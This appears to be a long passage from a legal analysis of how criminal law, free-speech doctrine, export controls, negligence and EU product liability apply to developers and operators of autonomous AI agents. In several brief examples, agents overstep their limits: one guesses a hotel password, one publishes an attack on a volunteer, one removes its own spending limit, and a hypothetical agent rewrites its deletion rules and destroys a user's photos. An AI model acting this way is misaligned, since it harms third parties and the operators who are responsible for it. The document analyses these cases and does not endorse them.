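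Under the ruling, not intending damage is no defence to a deliberate break-in. An operator who tells an agent to enter strangers' servers "without breaking anything" is in Morris's position if it breaks something. She can be liable even if she doesn't know which servers it will enter, since Morris didn't know where his worm would go.

The ruling is less threatening to an operator whose agent oversteps on its own. The prosecution still had to prove that Morris intended the access, and the Senate report the court relied on excluded "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" entry. If an operator asks for hotel prices and the agent unexpectedly guesses a hotel's password, she did not intend that access. But if she finds out and runs the agent again with the same instructions and tools, a prosecutor can argue that she meant the next break-in to happen.

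Congress has rewritten the offence since then. Section 1030(a)(5) of the US criminal code now covers three kinds of conduct:

- knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage, which usually carries up to ten years in prison
- intentionally gaining unauthorised access and recklessly causing damage, usually up to five years
- intentionally gaining unauthorised access and causing damage and loss, whatever the person thought about the damage, up to one year for a first offence

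Prosecutors use the most serious version against deliberate sabotage. The indictment in *United States vs. Dubranova* (2025), for example, alleges a conspiracy to intentionally damage computers by sending them programs and commands. The least serious version keeps the rule from Morris's case. Another appeals court reached the same result under an intermediate version of the statute in a 1996 case cited in Orin Kerr's *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003). British law has a similar range. Simple unauthorised access requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A person who recklessly impairs a computer through an act they know is unauthorised can get up to ten years in prison.

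Agents often break a website's rules without hacking into it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, an operator is much less likely to commit a crime if her agent logs in with her own account and then does something the site's terms forbid than if it uses somebody else's password.

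### Supplying tools to attackers

Many countries also punish people who supply the means of attack. The model for these laws is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making, selling, distributing or "otherwise making available" a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person does so without right and intends someone to use it for such a crime. The article excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

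According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters rejected a law limited to programs with no lawful use because it would have been almost impossible to enforce. They also rejected a law covering every program because it would have made guilt depend on intent alone. They settled on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. The report explains that "making available" includes putting a program online for others to use. Free publication on GitHub can therefore fall under Article 6, but the report is a commentary and does not bind any court.

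Britain and Germany each wrote the offence differently.

| Law | Programs covered | The supplier's state of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends criminal use | Each country sets its own |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends criminal use, or believes it is likely | Two years |
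| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Those whose purpose is computer crime | Intends or accepts that the program will help prepare an offence | Two years |

The British offence is the broadest as written. It covers Metasploit as well as a worm, and a supplier who believes criminal use is likely can be guilty without wanting it. The statute does not explain how "likely" applies to a program with thousands of users, where misuse of any particular copy may be unlikely even when misuse of some copy is almost certain. Crown Prosecution Service guidance reduces the risk to honest developers by directing prosecutors to consider whether a tool has a wide legitimate market and whether it was made solely for crime. Prosecutors should also consider whether the developer sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly, so vetted access can protect the developer as well as the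 public.

In Germany, liability under section 202c depends first on the program itself. Some security professionals feared that the section would make their ordinary tools illegal and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaints in May 2009 because the law did not threaten them. The court explained that the section covers a program only if its developer wrote it for committing crimes, rather than its merely being useful for them, and if that purpose shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. A general agent harness is clearly not covered. A harness that picks strangers' servers, breaks into them and hides itself might be, even if it was never advertised.

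The British and German offences can apply before anyone has carried out an attack. This makes them useful against a seller whose customers are hard to find, but a court may then have to judge a tool by what it might do.

### NanoCore and LuminosityLink

The United States has no equally general offence of supplying attack software. Federal prosecutors usually charge the developer with conspiracy, or with aiding and abetting a customer's break-in. Both charges require proof that the developer meant to help. Two prosecutions from the late 2010s show what evidence can be used to prove that intent.

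Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. Support staff use such programs every day, but NanoCore could also secretly switch on a webcam and steal passwords. In *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* (Poulsen, 2017), the law professor James Grimmelmann says that dual-use cases rarely lead to criminal liability without "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use". Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Huddleston had designed the program for break-ins, and they named HackForums, the site where he announced and supported it, eight times.

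Huddleston said that he had written a legitimate tool, that he cancelled the licences of customers who boasted about spying on people, and that nobody raided the makers of TeamViewer, a commercial program that criminals also used. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not think prosecutors were trying to outlaw such tools, and said the case would depend heavily on its facts. Krebs on Security (2017) gave a less favourable account of Huddleston, who also ran Net Seal, a licensing and payment service, and had received more than 25,000 payments from its customers. One customer, Zachary Shames, used Net Seal to sell a program that recorded victims' keystrokes. According to the indictment, over 3,000 people used that program to get into more than 16,000 computers.

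Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, so no jury weighed the two accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. The department's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) gives his sentence as 33 months in prison.

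Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* says he admitted knowing that some of them would use it to control people's computers without permission. He also helped customers do this through posts and group chats, and The Hacker News (2018) reports that he did so on his own website and HackForums. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison for conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to launder money, and removing property to prevent its seizure.

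Grubbs admitted knowing what some customers would do, whereas Huddleston admitted intending it. But Grubbs did more than know, because he also taught people how to intrude. Both men pleaded guilty, so neither case settles how much knowledge would have been enough for a conviction without the marketing and the help. The cases do explain why HD Moore never faced such charges over Metasploit, although it breaks into computers more effectively than NanoCore did. He offered it to people who test systems with permission, and his public statements were about defence.

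The developer of an agent creates the same kind of evidence in a support channel. Someone who asks how to stop the agent from pausing before it reads "my ex-girlfriend's email" has described a crime, and a developer who answers the technical question has helped with it. Refusing and removing the user leaves a record of the refusal. But cancelling licences did not protect Huddleston, who went on selling in the same place and, as the security researcher Allison Nixon pointed out to Krebs, had a large financial incentive to "play ignorant".

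### Tornado Cash and software nobody can stop

Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, is the leading test of whether developers can escape responsibility by giving up control of their software. Users pay a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's ability, including their own, to change or delete the contracts.

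People used Tornado Cash's pools to hide donations and savings, and North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024). The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property", which the court took to mean something a person can own and keep others from using. The unchangeable pools were not property because nobody could keep anyone out of them. Even the North Koreans could still use them after the sanctions, because the contracts kept running. The ruling did not cover contracts that the developers could still alter, and it left any change in the law to Congress.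 The Treasury lifted all its Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) reports.

The Fifth Circuit ruled on what the government could do to the code, not on whether its developers had committed a crime. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that prosecutors' powers remained largely intact. Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, went on trial in New York in July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the evidence was that he and his partners paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profit. Storm also knew that the proceeds of particular thefts went through the service, and he carried on after the FBI had publicly blamed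 North Korea for one of them.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree on the charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that, as of late August 2026, the judge had not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal and had set a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years. Storm's lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. That was a copyright case, so it helps him by analogy at most.

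The Justice Department has softened its policy. In an April 2025 memo, it told prosecutors to stop charging cryptocurrency services for what their users did. DL News points out that a footnote kept the existing approach to owners who know they are handling criminal money. Prosecutors pursued that theory against Storm. After the memo, they narrowed the licensing charge to focus on money he knew to be criminal, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

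Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew R. Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He said that contributors to an open-source project are not criminally liable unless they specifically intend to assist a crime, and that developers of neutral tools should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He also ruled out new charges of the narrowed kind where software is truly decentralised, only automates transfers between users, and leaves no third party in control of their money. But prosecutors would consider everything a person did, including any services provided with the code.

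This should reassure developers who publish an agent and do nothing more. However, it is a policy statement from a speech about cryptocurrency, so a later administration could reverse it, and it does not bind other countries. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, although he too had given up control of the pools. He appealed.

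Storm's supporters, on the other hand, exaggerate the risk to developers. The DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group, told the court that his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". But the prosecution's case rested on more than authorship, since Storm allegedly kept running a profitable service after he knew who was using it. A programmer who posts an agent and has no further involvement is in a much stronger legal position.

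Because of this distinction, a developer who thought only about prosecution might prefer to build an agent that nobody can stop. Someone who rents out the servers on which agents run, as Sigil Wen does for automatons, can switch off a harmful one, but also receives complaints and payments, and so may acquire the kind of knowledge that hurt Storm. Giving up that control would be worse for the public, and it would not be safe for the developer either, because a prosecutor could present the decision as part of a plan to help criminals.

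### Is publishing code free speech?

Publication is the hardest of the three acts to punish. At a workshop recorded by the National Academies, Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, discussed a hypothetical user who uploads a virus to a public bulletin board. Rasch thought the user might well escape punishment under the law of the time, because the statute punished unauthorised access and anyone was allowed to use the board. Present law also covers transmitting a harmful program, but only if the sender intends the damage. A programmer who posts clearly labelled code for others to read also has a defence under the First Amendment, which restricts the American government's power to punish speech.

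Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion over what people could publish. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they could decide it. People still often cite *Bernstein* as proof that code is speech.

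*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is sounder authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes a computer do something. The court said the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason. Because the export rules at issue had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

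*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a specific law can restrict code despite this protection. Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, and posted a program called DeCSS on its website. The program removed the copy protection from DVDs, and federal law prohibited distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that DeCSS was speech but upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Such a law is valid if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. Unlike a recipe, which a person must read and choose to follow, DeCSS unlocks a film even for a user who doesn't understand its code.

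Under these rulings, the American government could probably restrict a working agent that breaks into computers, but not an article explaining how it works. An agent's standing instructions are harder to classify, because a file like SOUL.md is ordinary English that a person can read as an essay and a harness can feed to a model as orders. A ban on publishing such a file by itself would closely resemble a ban on an idea, while a ban on packaging it with stolen passwords and a program that uses them would be more like the law in *Corley*.

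The First Amendment also gives little protection to someone who publishes in order to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a published manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. The publisher conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had intended to assist criminals, and the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. Few publishers would concede this, but advertisements and chat messages can also prove intent.

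### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Each country enforces it through its own law, and deliberate violations can be crimes. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined the term as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make the computer run instructions from an outside source.

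The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Security researchers pointed out that a report telling a foreign vendor how to exploit a flaw may contain that knowledge. When the United States proposed strict rules in May 2015, it received hundreds of mostly critical comments and went back to renegotiate the controls.

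In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents. American rules that took effect in March 2022 include these exemptions and another exception for many legitimate exports of security tools, though not to every country or government customer.

Wassenaar also excludes software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. A general harness such as OpenClaw would not be intrusion software anyway. Oddly, a developer who publishes an agent that does deliver exploits generally needs no licence, but one who keeps it private and sends it to a vetted researcher abroad may need one, unless an exemption applies. The University of Toronto could face this problem if foreign researchers apply for the code of its worm. A developer who plans to share an attack agent privately should first ask the national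 export authority whether a licence is needed. Asking is free in most countries but can take weeks.

### Three developers of the same agent

Suppose three developers publish identical code for an agent that checks whether leaked passwords still work on a company's login page. Companies and thieves both need this check.

A careless developer forgets to limit her agent to sites that its operator has permission to test. During her own trial run, the agent follows a link and logs in to a stranger's account. She has probably committed no crime under American or British law, because she did not intend that access. Publishing the agent doesn't make her guilty of supplying a criminal tool either, because she wrote it for testing and doesn't expect misuse. That changes if she sees the login in the log and runs the agent again without fixing it. Even if she is never prosecuted, the stranger may have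 a claim for compensation.

Another developer is careful about his own tests but indifferent to everyone else's. Shop owners tell him that thieves are using his agent to empty customers' accounts. He believes them, but he leaves the code as it is and stops reading his email. In the United States, such general knowledge is unlikely to be enough to convict him. The Supreme Court took a similar view in June 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers. It held that knowing some dealers sell to traffickers, and failing to stop them, did not amount to aiding the crime. The developer's risk would be far greater if he helped a particular thief, as Grubbs did, or ran a paid service for people he knew to be thieves. He is also at greater risk in Britain, because he now believes that criminals are likely to use what he supplies. Prosecutors there would have to decide whether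 the agent's legitimate users outweigh that. A German court would probably find that the program's purpose was still testing. He could improve his position everywhere by adding a check that the operator controls the site and by answering the shop owners.

The last developer announces the agent on a forum for account thieves with the slogan "empties wallets while you sleep". He charges nothing, which makes no difference to the British or German offence. The advertisement shows an intention that the code alone did not, and in Germany it is outward evidence of the program's purpose. American prosecutors would still need to prove either an agreement with a criminal or a crime committed by a user, but they should find one or the other among the forum members who use the agent. He could argue that his source code is speech, and *Junger* would support that argument, but it would not help him much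 because he would be charged with setting out to help thieves, and his own slogan is evidence of that intent.

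## Civil liability

The careless developer whose test agent logged in to a stranger's account probably committed no crime, but the stranger can still sue her for compensation. In Britain and the United States, people who sue usually only have to show that their version of events is more likely true than not. They don't have to prove that anyone meant harm, so a well-meaning developer has more to fear from a civil claim than from prosecution. A person who wins may still go unpaid if the developer doesn't have the money.

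The claim may rest on one of several rules. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. Strict liability requires no carelessness, so a company that blasts rock beside a village has to pay for the windows it breaks, however careful it was. Product liability makes manufacturers, and sometimes sellers, pay for harm from defective products. It is often strict, but the victim must still prove a defect, and a knife isn't defective just because it cuts someone.

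### Negligence and the Hand formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose an agent can permanently delete files without asking. Making it ask first by default would cost the developer $4,000 of work. Without that default, there is a 2% chance that the agent will do $1 million of harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000, or five times the cost of the work, so leaving the default out is negligent.

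This assumes that the default removes the whole risk. If operators approved most deletions without reading them, the default might only reduce the chance of harm from 2% to 1.7% and prevent $3,000 of expected harm, less than it costs. The burden on users also counts. If each of 10,000 operators lost $3 worth of time to the extra questions, the total burden would be $34,000. The developer could reasonably choose a narrower default, such as asking only before the agent deletes a whole folder.

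The formula also helps when nobody can predict which weekend projects will become popular. An expected harm of $20,000 across 10,000 operators is $2 per operator. If the agent has only 100 operators, the expected harm is $200 and the developer can fix the default later. Once it has more than 2,000, leaving the default unfixed becomes careless. A developer's duty can therefore grow with the project, although an update won't reach everyone who already has a copy.

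Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probability for a new agent. The formula is more useful for finding precautions that are obviously worth taking. For example, OpenClaw already had a sandbox, which stopped every attack in the ClawWorm tests. A developer with a similar option would find it hard to justify leaving it off for new users.

### Foreseeable harm and the operator's part

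Developers are liable for negligence only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, explains that courts look at industry standards, best practice and research to decide what reasonable care required. Courts expect more care as the risks become better known. Before February 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect an agent to publish an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. That argument has been much weaker since an agent did so in the matplotlib case. The victim only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

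Release norms can acquire legal weight without new legislation. If most developers ship their agents with a tested stop command, one who doesn't will have to explain why. But a developer who follows common practice can still be held liable. In a 1932 case, tugboats missed storm warnings because they had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried radios, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

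Liability also depends on the kind of loss. British and American courts readily award compensation for injuries and damaged property, but they are reluctant to make one stranger pay for another's purely financial loss. A shop that loses a day's sales because an agent overwhelms its website may therefore recover nothing in negligence.

Developers will often blame the operator, who chose the task and started the agent. In law, an intervening cause is an act that comes between the defendant's mistake and the harm. It frees the defendant from liability only if it was so unexpected, or so clearly someone else's decision, that the court treats it as the real cause. Developers can easily predict that some operators will click "approve" without reading, so they may still share the blame when that happens. An operator who removes the approval step and uses the agent to attack a business rival is much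 more likely to bear the blame alone.

When both the developer and the operator were careless, a court can divide the loss between them. Suppose the harm is $100,000 and the court finds the operator 70% responsible and the developer 30%. Under several liability, the developer owes $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, who must then try to recover $70,000 from the operator. American states differ on which rule they use. Joint and several liability is especially hard on a developer who has a house and a steady job when the operator is anonymous or has no money.

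Most open-source licences, including the MIT licence that Steinberger and Wen chose, provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Operators who use an agent on those terms may have given up their own claims, though consumer law can override the disclaimer. People who only receive the agent's emails never agreed to the licence, so it doesn't limit their right to sue. If they sue the developer, the MIT licence doesn't require the operator to reimburse the developer.

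### Tulip Trading and the duty to change code

An English case raised the possibility that open-source developers have to do more than avoid careless mistakes. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company controlled by the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had deprived it of the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It sued a group of Bitcoin developers and asked the court to make them write code that would restore its control of the bitcoin. It argued that the developers were fiduciaries, people who must by law act loyally in someone else's interests, as a trustee must.

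A High Court judge stopped the case at an early stage, but the Court of Appeal revived it on 3 February 2023 in *Tulip Trading -v- Van der Laan* (2023). Lord Justice Birss recognised that a win for Tulip would require "a significant development of the common law". He still saw a realistic argument that the developers were fiduciaries and that their duties might include adding code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety, as Rosling King's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023) reports.

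English law still has no ruling that open-source developers owe the duty Tulip alleged. The appeal judges decided only that the argument deserved a trial, and Tulip gave notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping the claim, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). A court also found that Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin was false. Lawyers quoted by the New Law Journal (2023) had feared that success for Tulip would expose anyone who had contributed open-source code to billion-dollar claims from people they had never dealt with.

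The argument also depended on Tulip's allegation that the developers controlled a network holding its property. A developer who publishes a harness and can't reach the copies has no comparable power. Sigil Wen is closer to the developers Tulip described, because automatons keep running on servers he rents out.

### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts connects this rule to IBM's 1979 principle that a computer can't be held accountable.

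AB 316 prevents developers from defending themselves by saying that an agent acted alone, but it doesn't make them automatically liable. If an agent removes its own spending limit, for example, its developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it or that something else caused the loss. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, either side can also present evidence that other people were at fault, such as a reckless operator. The law mostly shifts the argument from what the agent "decided" to what the people around it should have done. It applies to hobbyists as well as companies.

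American product liability is less of a threat to hobbyists. It traditionally applies to businesses that sell things, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle that question by classifying AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The act would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold.

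According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also make deployers, the people or companies that put a system to use, liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. PolicyRisk adds that the bill limits the developer's strict liability when a deployer makes a major unauthorised change. An open-source licence gives everybody permission to make changes, so an independent developer who uses one might not benefit from this limit unless courts interpret "unauthorised" broadly.

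Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says the bill would also cover harm from before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. That would be unfair to someone who gave away code under different rules and can't recall it. Two more senators had joined as sponsors by March 2026, but the bill was still in committee around June.

### What European law exempts

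*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Directive defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer wrote or supplied it outside a commercial activity. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the text, posting such software in a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit usually isn't either. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does requiring personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recitals also treat bare source code as information,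 not a product. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the German government's reason for the exemption is to keep incalculable risks from stifling innovation in the open-source community.

A low price therefore doesn't protect a business. Januschewsky, an Austrian sole trader who builds his own tools with Claude Code, was about to release an email app when he wrote *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). He concludes that a hobby project on GitHub is exempt but that a free tool on his company's website probably isn't. He also expects that anyone who adapts an open-source project and supplies it to customers will count as its manufacturer. The Directive supports this view if the changes are substantial, which roughly means that they alter what the product does and make it more dangerous.

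A court must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features when it decides whether the product is defective. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so listing an agent's possible failures in its README won't be enough. If an AI system's continuous learning changes it substantially, the law treats it as a new product from the time of the change. An agent released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if it substantially modified itself in January 2027.

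Each country must put the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Late in the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and five showed no public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private developer, so victims in countries that miss the deadline will have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive where they can.

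Countries can't raise or lower the general level of protection, but they keep some choices. Most, though not Finland, will let manufacturers escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter for agents, whose developers are likely to use that defence often.

Two other EU laws set safety duties, which courts can take into account when they decide whether a product was defective. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, except free software that its developer doesn't make money from. It also defines an open-source software steward as an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine them. An individual can't be a steward because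 the definition requires a legal entity, but the OpenClaw Foundation may well qualify.

Under the text adopted in 2024, most of these duties, including those of stewards, begin in December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or of a severe security incident, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident. A one-person business would struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline during a holiday.

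The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI safety, has its own exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, or practices that the Act bans. It also leaves some transparency duties in place, so the developer of an open-source agent may still have to make sure that strangers it talks to know it is an AI. An amending package has since scaled back the Act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

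### A deleted photo collection

Suppose Lena, who lives in Germany, installs an agent called Tidy in 2027 to sort the files on her laptop. Tidy can edit its own rules. It adds a rule that treats any file she hasn't opened for two years as clutter, and it deletes her family photographs. She has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €1,800 to get most of them back.

| Tidy's developer | Does the Directive apply? | What Lena must prove |
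|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteer | No | Carelessness, perhaps of a serious kind |
| Volunteer who takes donations | Probably not, unless donations work like a price | The same |
| Developer who sells hosting | Yes for the hosted version, and probably for the free one | A defect that caused the loss |
| Company that built Tidy into a product | Yes | A defect that caused the loss |

Lena has to rely on ordinary German law to sue the unpaid volunteer. She can argue that letting an agent rewrite its own deletion rules was careless, but a court may treat free software as a gift, and German law makes givers liable only for intent or gross negligence. Her case would be much stronger if the volunteer had ignored earlier reports of missing files from other users.

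The Directive doesn't say how to treat donations, but the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act offer some guidance. Under these, accepting donations without intending to make a profit isn't commercial, but taking more than the software costs to develop and provide may be. A volunteer who receives €40 a month towards a server is therefore probably exempt, while one who receives €6,000 a month and gives new versions only to donors is effectively charging for them.

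The developer who sells hosting is liable to customers who pay for it. If Lena uses the free download, he will say that he supplied it as a hobby. She can answer that the download advertises his paid service, and the Directive covers free products supplied in the course of a business. Her argument seems stronger, although Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that courts still have to work out when a software fault leads to compensation.

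He might also argue that Tidy was safe at release and only later created the dangerous rule. This defence is weak because Tidy could rewrite deletion rules from the start. The Directive also withdraws the defence when the fault lies in software still under the manufacturer's control, which generally includes software the manufacturer can update.

In the last case, a company has built a volunteer's free copy of Tidy into a home storage device. The company is liable for the free component as if it had written the code, while the volunteer remains exempt. If the company tries to recover its loss from the volunteer, the "as is" licence it accepted when it used the code will be an obstacle.

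Lena's burden of proof against either business is fairly light. Deleting photographs when asked to sort them is probably an obvious malfunction, which lets the court presume a defect. The court can also order the business to hand over relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the business refuses. It may reduce her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the loss, for example because she ignored an update that would have prevented it, but not on the ground that a hacker also contributed. No licence can exclude her claim.

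She can recover the €1,800. She would have had no such cost if a free backup had existed, and the Directive doesn't cover files that she also used for work. A German court would probably award nothing for the photographs that nobody can restore, because German courts rarely compensate people for sentimental value. If Tidy had sent her savings to a stranger instead, the Directive would not help her because it excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear such losses themselves.

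### Would stricter liability work?

Many developers own very little, and any proposal to make them pay for harm has to account for that. The developer in the Hand example can prevent a 2% chance of $1 million in harm with $4,000 of work. If she has $50,000 in savings, she can't lose more than that, so the expected cost of being sued is only 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. If she were purely self-interested, she would skip the precaution unless she had at least $200,000 to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It weakens strict liability as much as negligence.

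**Strict liability for dangerous autonomy** would still help some victims, because they would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done. It makes most sense for agents that can rewrite their own limits, hold their own money and start copies that nobody can stop. Extending it to every autonomous agent would discourage useful work. Suppose an agent released for free saves 10,000 people $50 each and causes $20,000 of expected harm. The public gains a net $480,000, but the developer earns nothing and would have to pay for the harm. A developer with assets to lose would sensibly keep the agent private, while an anonymous one would still publish it.

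Compulsory insurance would help ensure that there is money to pay a victim's claim. Interface suggests a scheme for agents similar to British law on self-driving cars, under which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The requirement would be harder to enforce for agents, because cars have number plates, while nobody checks for an insurance certificate when a programmer uploads code. The premium in the example would also have to be at least $20,000 to cover the expected harm, which would end most hobby projects or lead their developers to release anonymously.

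Insuring operators is more practical. The same risk, spread over 10,000 operators, comes to $2 each before the insurer's costs. A hosting company could include the cover in the price of a server, which would protect victims even if the agent's author was anonymous. This would not cover agents that run at home, and insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate harm. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* cites a European Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU are already insured. That is reassuring about companies, but the figure does not include software that nobody sells.

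A safe harbour would protect developers who follow recognised release norms. It would be separate from the promises that protect people who report flaws. A court could presume that a developer took reasonable care if she released the agent with restrictive defaults, a tested stop command and a working address for security reports. The victim could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew about a specific danger and ignored it. Full immunity would be a mistake, since a checklist soon falls behind the technology and established companies might write it to suit themselves.

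This proposal does the least damage to open-source work and gives anonymous authors a reason to identify themselves, perhaps privately to a foundation. It does little for victims of a developer with no assets. It also has to be cheap to follow. The developer with $50,000 would still not spend $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, although the prospect of legal fees might persuade her. If a foundation supplied ready-made code for approvals and isolation that she could add for $400, she would have a good reason to use it.

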